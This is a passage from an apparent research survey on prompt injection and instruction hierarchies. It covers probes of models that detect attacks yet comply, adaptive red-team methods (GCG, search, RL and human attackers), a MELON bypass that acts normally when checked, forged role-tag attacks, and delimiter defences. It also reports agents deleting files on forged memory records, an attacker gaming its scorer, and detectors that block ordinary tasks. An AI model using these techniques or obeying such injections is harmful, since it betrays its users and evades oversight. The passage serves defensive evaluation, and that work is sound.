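Other researchers have found information about a conflict inside models that then follow the wrong instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that followed the system prompt less often than its same-channel control predicted. They trained probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict which instruction the reply would follow. The best probe reached 0.97 balanced accuracy. A baseline classifier given only the type of constraint, the framings and which side had which constraint reached 0.80, so the hidden state contained information beyond these features. On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the probes reached 0.95 and 0.93, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 for the baselines.

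This probe predicts the outcome, not the speaker. It could do so equally well if the model had treated the user's instruction as the system's, so the 0.97 figure is compatible with role confusion.

Their steering experiment gives stronger evidence that the model could have obeyed. During generation, they replaced each hidden state h at layer 12 with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength and v is a direction associated with following the system. To find v, they averaged the directions of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict. At α = 7, compliance with the system instruction rose from 0.132 to 0.530, not counting replies that had degenerated into repetition or other broken text. The model was evidently still able to use the system instruction in many of the trials where it normally followed the user.

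The effect was uneven, and nearly absent in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 0.156, so accurate prediction did not reliably indicate effective steering. The experiment covered only one model and four conflicts, all about matters such as verb tense and list format.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied the same model with 120,000 prompts. In some, the system message conflicted with the user message. In others, the user message contained both conflicting instructions and attributed them to sources such as a majority and a minority of experts. Zeng measured how much attention to each instruction pushed the model towards or away from the first token of its reply, and counted a conflict as detected if the two instructions pushed in opposite directions.

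| Conflict | Detected | Primary instruction prevailed when detected |
|---|---|---|
| System v. user | 25.61% | 10.92% |
| Majority v. minority | 16.42% | 71.74% |

The model detected conflicts between system and user instructions more often, but it rarely followed the system instruction. Zeng concludes that the model detects these conflicts but fails to resolve them in the system's favour. This is a weak sense of "detect", because two instructions can favour different words without the model representing which one has authority.

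Zeng's steering also failed to restore priority to the system's instructions. In a test of reply length, the steering direction shortened the reply whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. According to the conference summary of *Who is In Charge?*, random directions also raised compliance. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) later adapted Zeng's attribution method to choose which of a model's stored attention values to edit.

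### Recognising an attack and acting on it

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect a different signal, the presence of an injected attack in the latest tool result. They tested eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. On attacks, agent instructions and task types absent from the probes' training data, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. It was 0.999 on Qwen3-8B for attacks that another model had rewritten until they succeeded, so the signal was present even when the agent did what the attacker wanted. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap.

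Researchers had the probe trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. In difficult agent tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B. These models could act safely once prompted to consider the risk. Because the warning provided that prompt, the result doesn't show that they had already understood the danger.

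Written reasoning gives more direct evidence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a further result from Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B faced an injection and the probe flagged it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it did not discuss the risk.

Such cases can be easy to overcount. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested agents with a forged memory record that claimed special authority and told them to delete files. The first version, from August 2026, reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected the fabrication in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files in 99.3%. Leong withdrew that interpretation in the October revision because the scoring had searched for words such as "fabricated", and so counted replies that said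 there was *no* sign of fabrication. When Leong repeated the test, two judge models agreed on a detection in none of 150 replies.

In a separate test with newly written records, Leong told ten hosted models to inspect the record before acting. When the models expressed doubt about the record, they usually did not delete files. They deleted files in 509 of 3,000 trials, and only 25 of those replies (4.9%) expressed doubt. GPT-4.1-mini's behaviour depended on the inspection instruction. With one version, it expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in 6 others. With a longer version that also told it to proceed with the user's request, it never expressed doubt and always deleted the files.

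The test has weaknesses as a measure of recognition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also flagged a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials, so the instruction to inspect the record prompted some of the suspicion. The system prompt also didn't forbid deletion, so deleting the files didn't break a rule from a higher-ranked source.

### Misperception and disobedience as separate stages

Kariyappa and Suh divide failures into stages, and their definition of a resolution failure covers two kinds of error. A model may attribute an instruction to the wrong source, as in role confusion, or attribute it correctly but apply the wrong ranking. Laddha and colleagues quote a reply from Qwen3.5-27B that shows the second kind. The model listed all five conflicting instructions with their correct sources, then followed the user over the operator's policy because the user's request was the most immediate.

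A model can also choose the right instruction and then carry it out badly. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* sorted failures from nine models and found that this was the most common type for eight of them, including 80.8% of failures on Qwen3.5-9B. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes, since the scoring required an exact match with the correct output of a text-processing task.

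Gupta and Tembey compared these kinds of signals on the same prompts. They gave Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B 2,000 injected prompts each and measured how well five methods separated the attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts. They scored successful and failed attacks separately. The table gives the AUROCs.

| What the method reads | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
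|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attack-related concepts (J-lens) | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure, as in Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Systemness of the injected text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The two methods that detect signs of an attack worked better on attacks that failed. This makes sense if a model that represents text as an attack is also more likely to reject it. Systemness and diverted attention were better at detecting attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model may first represent an instruction as suspicious and then, separately, let it influence the reply. The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording and type, which could explain some of the pattern.

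The accounts are therefore mostly compatible. Ye and colleagues' experiments show that style and declarations affect how a model represents a speaker, and that this representation predicts whether an attack works. The evidence goes against their stronger conclusion that prompt injection is a failure of perception and not of obedience. Qwen3-8B sometimes identified a risk but did not act on it, and Qwen3.5-27B named its sources correctly before choosing the wrong one. How often each failure occurs is still unknown, because no study has measured together how a model represents the speaker, what it states that it has identified, and what it then does, across a range of current models.

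### What linear probes can establish

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) trained probes to read a source's authority from hidden states. The probes transferred between facts about states and facts about countries with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But intervening along the direction the probes found changed the model's choice of source by at most 0.038.

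A probe may also detect something other than the property it is named for. Leong's probes identified whether text came from the system, a user, retrieval or memory with 97.5 to 100% accuracy in four open-weight models. Removing the role markers and delimiters reduced their accuracy to chance. Leong then ran a controlled test on Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B that kept the role tags the same and varied who the text said was speaking. The probes perfectly distinguished two phrasings attributed to the same source, so they could have been detecting the wording. The test met its preset stopping condition and supports no conclusion about whether the models represent sources abstractly.

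Ye and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training their probes on identical passages. They found that style and tags activate the same probe, but the model might also record the tag in a direction the probe ignores. They varied the text to change its CoTness or Userness but did not edit the hidden states directly, so they can't rule out that wording that raises Userness also helps an attack in some other way. Changing only the role direction inside the model, with the text held fixed, would test this.

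Asking the model directly cannot replace a probe. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas with equal authority. When asked whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of replies. During ordinary tasks, they stated that the personas were incompatible in only 7% of replies and mentioned no tension in 50%. The direct question may have led them to notice the conflict.

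Probing requires access to hidden states, so most of this work uses open-weight models, and fairly small ones. Ye and colleagues probed four models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters, but they ran their two tests of how attack success varies with probe score only on gpt-oss-20b. Zeng's results and the steering by Balp-Straffon and colleagues come from a single 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024. Dong and colleagues worked at a far larger scale, but their probe detects injected attacks rather than perceived speakers. Attacks using forged reasoning also worked on closed models, including GPT-5, but outside researchers cannot check whether role confusion was the cause.

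## How an adaptive red-team evaluation is run

IHEval, IH-Benchmark and Ye and colleagues' tests of forged reasoning all used text that researchers prepared in advance. A real attacker can watch an attempt fail and then try something else. An adaptive red-team evaluation gives the tester the same freedom. (Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

### Why fixed attack lists overstate robustness

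In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

A static attack set overstates robustness partly because developers have already seen it. They may train a model on those attacks or similar ones, and the model can learn to recognise their phrasing. The InjecAgent benchmark, for example, has a plain version of each attack and an "enhanced" version that adds an emphatic order to ignore all earlier instructions. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that this addition raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.3-70B from 69% to 93%, but lowered it on GPT-4o from 8.3% to 3.8%. The researchers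 suspect that newer models have learned to ignore this blatant wording. If so, the supposedly stronger attack makes those models look safer than they are.

An attack from a static set can also fail every time against a model that an adaptive attack often defeats. In the AgentDojo benchmark, simulated agents handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat, and the attacker's text arrives in a tool result. Nasr and colleagues tried the benchmark's standard attack on GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, in 80 scenarios. It failed in all of them, while their adaptive search attack succeeded in 75%.

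### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose: the attacker writes one or more candidate texts.
2. Score: the attacker runs them against the defended system and rates how close each came to the goal.
3. Select: the attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
4. Update: the attacker uses the results to change how it produces the next batch.

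Suppose an agent reads a calendar entry, and an attacker wants text in that entry to make the agent send an email to an outside address. If the agent ignores the first candidate text, that text gets a low score. If a second candidate leads the agent to draft the email but ask the user before sending it, the attacker keeps that text, because a small change may be enough to make the agent send the email without asking. With only a yes-or-no result, both candidates would count as failures, and the search would be close to guessing.

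Attackers differ in how much of the target model they can see. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read the generated text, sometimes along with the probability of each token.

| Family of attack | Access it needs | What guides the next attempt |
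|---|---|---|
| Gradient | White-box | How each possible token change would affect the chance of the desired output |
| Reinforcement learning | Black-box, though some scoring rules use token probabilities | A numerical score, which also changes the attacking model's weights |
| Search | Black-box | The agent's replies and tool calls, and a score based on them |
| Human | Black-box | A person's reading of what the agent did |

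In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes a text, receives the target's output and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 of these sessions for each sample and updated the attacking model to favour whatever had scored well. OpenAI has since used this approach on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that the company trained through self-play and then used to make GPT-5.6 more robust. Once developers have trained a model against a particular attacker, they need to test it with a different one, because reusing the first would only measure resistance to familiar attacks.

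The search attack did not change the attacking model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier candidates in batches of eight, a critic model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied pool of good candidates to rewrite again. The attack could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario.

For the human attack, Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. The organisers did not tell them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

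### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is the standard white-box attack. It adds a short string of tokens to the attacker's instruction and alters the string until the model produces a chosen output. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, write its objective as

maximise log P(y* | p ‖ s) over s

where p is the prompt, including the injected instruction, s is the added string, ‖ joins the two, and y* is the output the attacker wants. Trying every string is impossible. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ of them. GCG narrows the search as follows:

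1. It starts with filler, often a row of exclamation marks.
2. It calculates a gradient that estimates, for every position in the string, how swapping in each other token would change the objective.
3. It picks a batch of promising single-token swaps and runs the model on each to measure the real effect, because the estimates are rough.
4. It keeps the best swap and repeats until the model outputs y* or the steps run out.

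The original version of GCG takes 500 steps and tries 512 swaps at each, so it runs the model 256,000 times to produce one 20-token string. That is 320 times the limit Nasr and colleagues set for their search attack. The string usually looks like gibberish, so GCG shows that text can override a control signal without persuading a human reader.

Yang and colleagues note that the method's success also depends heavily on the starting string. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, had to adapt the method before it would work on agents. They targeted a sentence in which the agent agrees to act, because an exact tool call is long and one wrong character breaks it. They also discarded any string whose tokens changed when it was converted to text and tokenized again.

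Even then, GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attacks on Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.2% for a black-box search called TAP. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's lower rate to its instability at practical budgets. TAP also had the advantage of using GPT-5 as its attacking model. They found that stronger attacking models wrote better injections, but some safety-trained models refused to write any, which a tester could mistake for robustness in the target.

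### Results for the 12 defences

Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that alter the prompt, three that retrain the model, four that use a separate model as a detector, and two that rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. For each defence, they chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work. They used the gradient attack only on RPO, a jailbreak defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO without needing gradients.

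The detector PIGuard worked better than most, but the search attack still succeeded in 71% of scenarios when PIGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the same model, attacks got past the other three detectors in 90 to 94% of scenarios. The delimiter defence Spotlighting and the token-based defences StruQ and Meta SecAlign also failed.

The study mostly used each defence's original benchmark, so its percentages are not comparable across defences. It left out systems such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not change such a plan, so the attack would have failed. These systems limit the tasks an agent can do, but the study is not evidence that attackers can get past them with injected text.

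People and the search attack both tried 29 of the scenarios. The search attack broke 69% of them, and the people together broke all 29. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search attack. Automated attacks were therefore already about as good as a determined individual in 2025, but a large group of people could still break a defence that survived one automated run.

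A failed attack is weaker evidence about a defence than a successful one. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules enforced outside the model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. A hand-written attack designed around the defence succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. Progent may be hard to beat, or the adaptive attack may have been poor. Narisetty and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with rules outside the model being harder to defeat than a detector.

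### What the attacker knows and how long it tries

MELON is one of the two secret-based defences. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and it raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about how the defence worked, and in 95% when it was given the paper and the code. It found text that told the agent to carry out the attack during the user's task but behave normally when asked for a summary.

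Results also depend on what the attacker can see during the test. When testing the detectors, Nasr and colleagues gave the search attack each detector's confidence score, which an outsider would seldom have. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) varied whether the attacker could read the target's reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61% when it was visible.

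Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an attacker made up of 16 agents that share notes and look at one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to trigger an unrelated and usually harmless tool call, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the user books a tutor. A harmless goal, like the French summary in the earlier password example, tests whether the model respects an instruction's source. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attack failed, with Google's external filters switched off.

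| Attacking model | Attempts allowed | Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted | Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 34% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 10% | 66% |

A developer who used the weaker attacker and stopped at 150 attempts would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon was perfectly robust. With the stronger attacker and 320 attempts, attacks succeeded in a third of the scenarios. In the older study by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but the newer results show no sign of a plateau by 150.

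An attacker may also use what it learns in one scenario in later ones, and an evaluation that starts every scenario from scratch can't measure this effect. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without stored strategies, the target resisted in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could save each strategy that worked and reuse it later, resistance fell to 5%.

Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so researchers often test few scenarios. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) applies six black-box attacks to 40 test cases, ten from each of four AgentDojo domains. If every attack failed on 40 randomly chosen cases, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

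### Success per attempt and per scenario

An attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that worked or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, and the two can differ greatly. In the human competition, successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON rounded to 0.0% of submissions, yet Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge.

Attack success rates per submission also depend on who submits. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% succeeded with the detector PromptGuard. This is probably because the people attacking the defended version were more skilled or reused text that had already worked, rather than because the detector made the model easier to fool.

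If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts would therefore usually fail at least once against someone who tries 100 times.

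However, attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. If an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the others, its average success rate is 1%, and after 100 attempts on each scenario it has still broken only 1% of them, far less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are stronger than the first.

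Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, show how far off the formula can be. In coding environments, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Assuming instead that 37% of scenarios were immune and each attempt had a 7.5% chance in the rest gives 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, which fits much better. Other explanations could fit three numbers equally well, and a better attack might succeed in the "immune" scenarios. But the pattern suggests that the average combines a large group of easy scenarios with another group that is much harder.

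A success rate for repeated attempts needs a clear definition. Hofer and colleagues report that TAP's success rate on GPT-5 was about 5%, and 30% when they counted a scenario as a success if any of four independent attempts worked. Four attempts that each succeed in 5% of scenarios can together succeed in at most 20%, so the two figures presumably count attempts differently.

### Judging whether an attack worked

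Attackers need a score that rewards partial progress, but the final count should include only attacks that achieved their goal. Kurakin and colleagues give 0.4 points for calling the right tool and 0.6 for using the correct arguments, and they count only a score above 0.99 as a success. AgentDojo checks the simulated environment after the agent has finished, for example to see whether it sent the email the attacker asked for. This is safer than asking a language model whether the agent seems to have complied, because attackers can fool that model too.

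Automatic scoring rules still produce errors. Kurakin and colleagues compare text arguments by the characters they contain, ignoring order, so a booking reference with two digits swapped would count as a perfect match. One of Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attackers learned to exploit a worse loophole by repeating a phrase many times. This made the target model likely to echo the phrase, which earned a high score without revealing anything about the defence, so the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand. In the human competition, judges also heard appeals from participants whose working attacks the software had marked as failures.

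A benchmark can create false successes. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful when the agent uses the attacker's tool, but it also adds that tool to the agent's plan without the agent's input. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this step, the measured attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from about 70% to 9%. They also found attacks in InjecAgent that an agent could reasonably follow, such as a message asking for traffic priority for an emergency vehicle. A person needs to review a sample of both recorded successes and recorded failures, since errors in either group change the rate.

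### Controls for weak baselines and over-refusal

Comparing the defended model with an undefended one shows how much of the result comes from the defence. The table gives results from Nasr and colleagues for GPT-5 Mini, alone and with four added defences.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Scenarios broken, static attack | Scenarios broken, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 75% |
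| PromptGuard | 77% | 0% | 75% |
| MELON | 66% | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 61% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% |

The model had a perfect score on the static attack both with each defence and with none. PromptGuard made no difference against the search attack. PIGuard and Model Armor helped, but the agent completed fewer of its ordinary tasks with them in place.

A defence can stop every attack by making the agent useless. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that one detector stopped every attack on GPT-4o but cut the share of tasks it solved from 52% to 7%. They recommend measuring task completion both with and without an attack. Measuring completion under attack needs care because some AgentDojo injections overwrite information that the task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attacker can't finish the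 task. After they fixed these cases and some overly strict scoring rules, GPT-4o's completion rate under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

Ordinary tasks alone may not reveal over-refusal. Recipes, manuals and office emails are full of imperatives, and a defence that deletes anything phrased as a command will damage them. Three trials with the page of printer instructions from the earlier example can test for this:

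- The user asks for a summary, and the agent should describe the steps without carrying them out.
- The user asks the agent to set up the printer, and the agent should follow the steps.
- An attacker adds a step that sends a private file elsewhere, and the agent should set up the printer without taking that step.

A model that ignores every instruction on the page passes the first trial and fails the other two.

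### Testing in stages

Bhagwatkar and colleagues use a design that takes less compute because it runs the strongest attack only when weaker ones fail. Stage 1 uses a standard AgentDojo attack. If that fails, stage 2 uses seven templates that disguise the instruction as routine information, some with an obvious fake attack nearby as a decoy. If those also fail, a language model rewrites the attack for ten rounds in stage 3, using a description of the defence and the defence's response to each attempt.

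They tested two defences that use a language model to clean tool results. PromptArmor finds suspected injections and cuts them out, while their own Sanitizer rewrites the whole result to leave them out. The table shows what share of scenarios in AgentDojo's workplace-chat domain each stage added.

| Defence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
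| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

The Sanitizer had stopped essentially every standard AgentDojo attack on GPT-4o, but it did considerably worse in the later stages. Those stages also showed that prepared disguises, which an attacker could reuse, get past PromptArmor, while more than half of the successful attacks on the Sanitizer had to be tailored to it.

The stage 3 column is easy to misread because each stage tests only the scenarios that survived the earlier ones. PromptArmor had 28% of its scenarios left before stage 3, so the adaptive attack broke 3.5 / 28 = 12.5% of those, compared with 17.5 / 87.5 = 20% for the Sanitizer. The scenarios left for PromptArmor were probably the hardest, so these two rates don't show which defence works better against adaptive attacks.

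### Whether the attacker is realistic

A developer might object that nobody attacking a commercial product has its weights, its training history and unlimited computing time. In support of this view, Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker without access to the target faces a real barrier. Many attempts might also alert the provider. Nasr and colleagues accept that they did not measure how hard each defence is to break. They assume a well-equipped attacker because they want to know whether the defence works at all.

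Attacks that used no gradients broke all 12 defences, so the results depend less on unusual access than the objection suggests. When the search attack succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. An attacker who can open an account with the same product can test attacks there and send the victim only the version that works.

Yang and colleagues assume the tester has even more access, which they justify by comparison with cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system. Their tester can use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during its defensive training. The tester first attacks an early checkpoint that is still vulnerable, then uses the successful string as the starting point for attacking the next one. Outsiders don't have these checkpoints, but Yang and colleagues found that strings developed this way also worked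 on a separately released model, and that someone with only the original and defended weights could approximate the missing checkpoints by blending the two. The test therefore exposed weaknesses that attackers without the checkpoints could also use.

This reply is convincing for models with public weights. For a closed model, a successful white-box attack indicates what someone may find later, but the developer still needs to know how often an outsider with a limited budget would succeed today. An evaluation can report both the white-box result and the outsider's success rate.

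### A reporting checklist

Readers often cannot repeat an adaptive test, since many researchers withhold their attack software for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one reproducible open-source adaptive attacker, and it broke just 2 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The written account therefore has to carry more of the evidence. It should include:

- the model version, the date, and every filter or rule that was active outside the model;
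- what the attacker knew about the defence, the prompt and the user's task, and whether it could see token probabilities, reasoning or detector scores;
- the attacking model, the number of attempts, the computing cost, and whether the attacker carried lessons from one scenario to another;
- success per attempt and per scenario at several budgets, with the number of scenarios and the uncertainty;
- results for each attack separately, and the share of scenarios broken by at least one of them;
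- the exact definition of success, the judge, and how many successes and failures a person checked;
- the same attacks on the undefended model, with a new search for each defence instead of text reused from another;
- tasks completed with and without an attack, including harmless documents that contain commands and cases where the agent should follow the document.

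## Delimiters and marking written into the prompt

Many developers pay for access to a model they cannot retrain, but they can change its prompt. They can put markers around outside text, transform that text, or repeat the user's request after it. These defences take little effort to add and work with almost any model.

Delimiters and other markings in the prompt can fail in two ways. In a structural failure, the attacker's text closes or forges the boundary, so the model reads part of the data as though it came from another source. In a semantic failure, the boundary stays intact, but the model follows the text inside it. A better marker can prevent structural failures but may have no effect on semantic ones.

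### What the defences do to a sentence

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a note that reads "Water the plants on Friday." The table shows what each defence puts in the prompt.

| Defence | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<Water the plants on Friday.>>` |
| Marking every word | `Water^the^plants^on^Friday.` |
| Encoding, here in base64 | `V2F0ZXIgdGhlIHBsYW50cyBvbiBGcmlkYXku` |
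| Task repetition | `Summarise this note. Water the plants on Friday. Summarise this note.` |
| Random delimiter | `#7f3k9q# Water the plants on Friday. #7f3k9q#`, with a different code next time |
| Image rendering | A picture of the sentence, in black type on white |

The first three are forms of Spotlighting, a Microsoft method described in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024). In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text. Delimiting marks only the start and end of a document, while marking every word marks the whole text. Encoding makes the difference even more obvious, but the model has to decode the document before using it.

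Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the proper answer. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, 50 to 60% of attacks succeeded. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document hardly helped. Adding delimiters cut the rate by about half, marking every word cut it to 3.1%, and encoding the text cut it to zero. Marking did not reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy on four language benchmarks, but encoding reduced it severely. GPT-4 processed encoded text well on most tasks.

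These results come from 2023 models and variations on one static attack. Hines and colleagues advised against plain delimiting because an attacker can easily forge the closing symbol. They also pointed out weaknesses in the simplest versions of the other two forms. If the software marks only the spaces, an attacker can write without spaces. If it encodes text with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, an attacker can submit already shifted text, which the defence will turn back into plain English. Base64 avoids this problem because its output contains no spaces, so no input can produce an ordinary sentence.

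They recommended changing the marker for every request. If the marker has k characters, each from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. With five characters from a set of 30, that is about 1 in 24 million.

Hines and colleagues compare the underlying problem to one in early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the caller's voice. Using separate frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people could still make free calls by imitating the tones. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving control signals to a separate channel, but a change to the prompt cannot give a language model such a channel.

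### Forged chat turns

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how often attacks using forged role tags in tool outputs succeed. In one version, they put an attention-grabbing opening under a forged system tag and the attacker's instruction under a forged user tag. In another, they forged a seven-turn conversation in which the user and assistant gradually agree that the attacker's request is a sensible part of the task.

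They also tried both texts without the forged tags, which helps separate the effect of the structure from that of the persuasion. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025.

| Text in the tool output | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 5.2% | 15.1% |
| Instruction in forged turns | 32.1% | 45.9% |
| Persuasive conversation, plain text | 20.0% | 7.7% |
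| Persuasive conversation in forged turns | 39.0% | 52.3% |

Forged tags raised the success rate of both texts on both benchmarks. Without the tags, the conversation helped the attacker on AgentDojo but did worse than a plain instruction on InjecAgent. On GLM-4.5, the conversation succeeded in 0.1% of InjecAgent attacks as plain text and 71.5% with forged tags. The effect of persuasive text can therefore depend on whether the model treats the structure around it as genuine.

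A model that has learned to follow role tags may be especially vulnerable to forged ones. On AgentDojo, forged turns raised the attack success rate against gpt-oss-120b from 0.3% to 51.4%. Chang and colleagues suggest that clear role tags give a forgery more authority. Their evidence is that forged turns hardly changed the attack success rate on InjecAgent for Grok-2, whose format has only light separators.

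Attackers don't need to know which model they are attacking. Tags copied from Qwen-3's format raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 9.6% to 31.7% on InjecAgent, although GPT-4o's own format is secret. But copied tags don't always work. GLM-4.5 followed 57% of injections in its own format and almost none in any other. Chang and colleagues therefore combined the tags of several models in one attack, which beat plain injection on all three models they tested.

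Software can find and delete role tags in tool outputs, so the researchers also changed 10% of the characters in each forged template at random. The damaged templates still worked better than plain injections. Few of the altered tags would match a model's reserved tokens, so a close resemblance seems to be enough. This makes structural and semantic failures harder to distinguish, because a misspelt tag is ordinary text that looks like structure. The result also fits Ye and colleagues' experiments, in which models inferred a speaker's role from style.

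On Qwen-3 and Grok-3, forged turns and persuasive conversations succeeded more often against an agent defended with delimiters or task repetition than the plain attack did against an undefended agent.

### What escaping and filtering can guarantee

Applications often build prompts with templating engines, which insert text into a fixed layout. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, June 2026) studies one called Handlebars. If a developer puts a slot's name in double braces, Handlebars applies HTML escaping to the inserted text, which rewrites characters such as angle brackets and quotation marks. Triple braces insert the text unchanged. HTML escaping stops attackers from adding code to web pages, so a developer might expect it to protect prompts too.

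Rewriting certain characters protects only against role markers that use those characters. It breaks tags in angle brackets but leaves Markdown headings and speaker names followed by a colon unchanged. Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four models to measure the effect. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini abandoned its task and output the attacker's chosen word.

| Forged role marker | Marker types that survive escaping | Success without escaping | Success with escaping |
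|---|---|---|---|
| None, bare instruction | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |
| Speaker name and colon | All | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown heading | All | 88% | 88% |
| XML tags | None | 94% | 75% |
| Llama 3 tags | None | 56% | 12% |
| Llama 2 tags | One third | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML tags | None | 15% | 10% |

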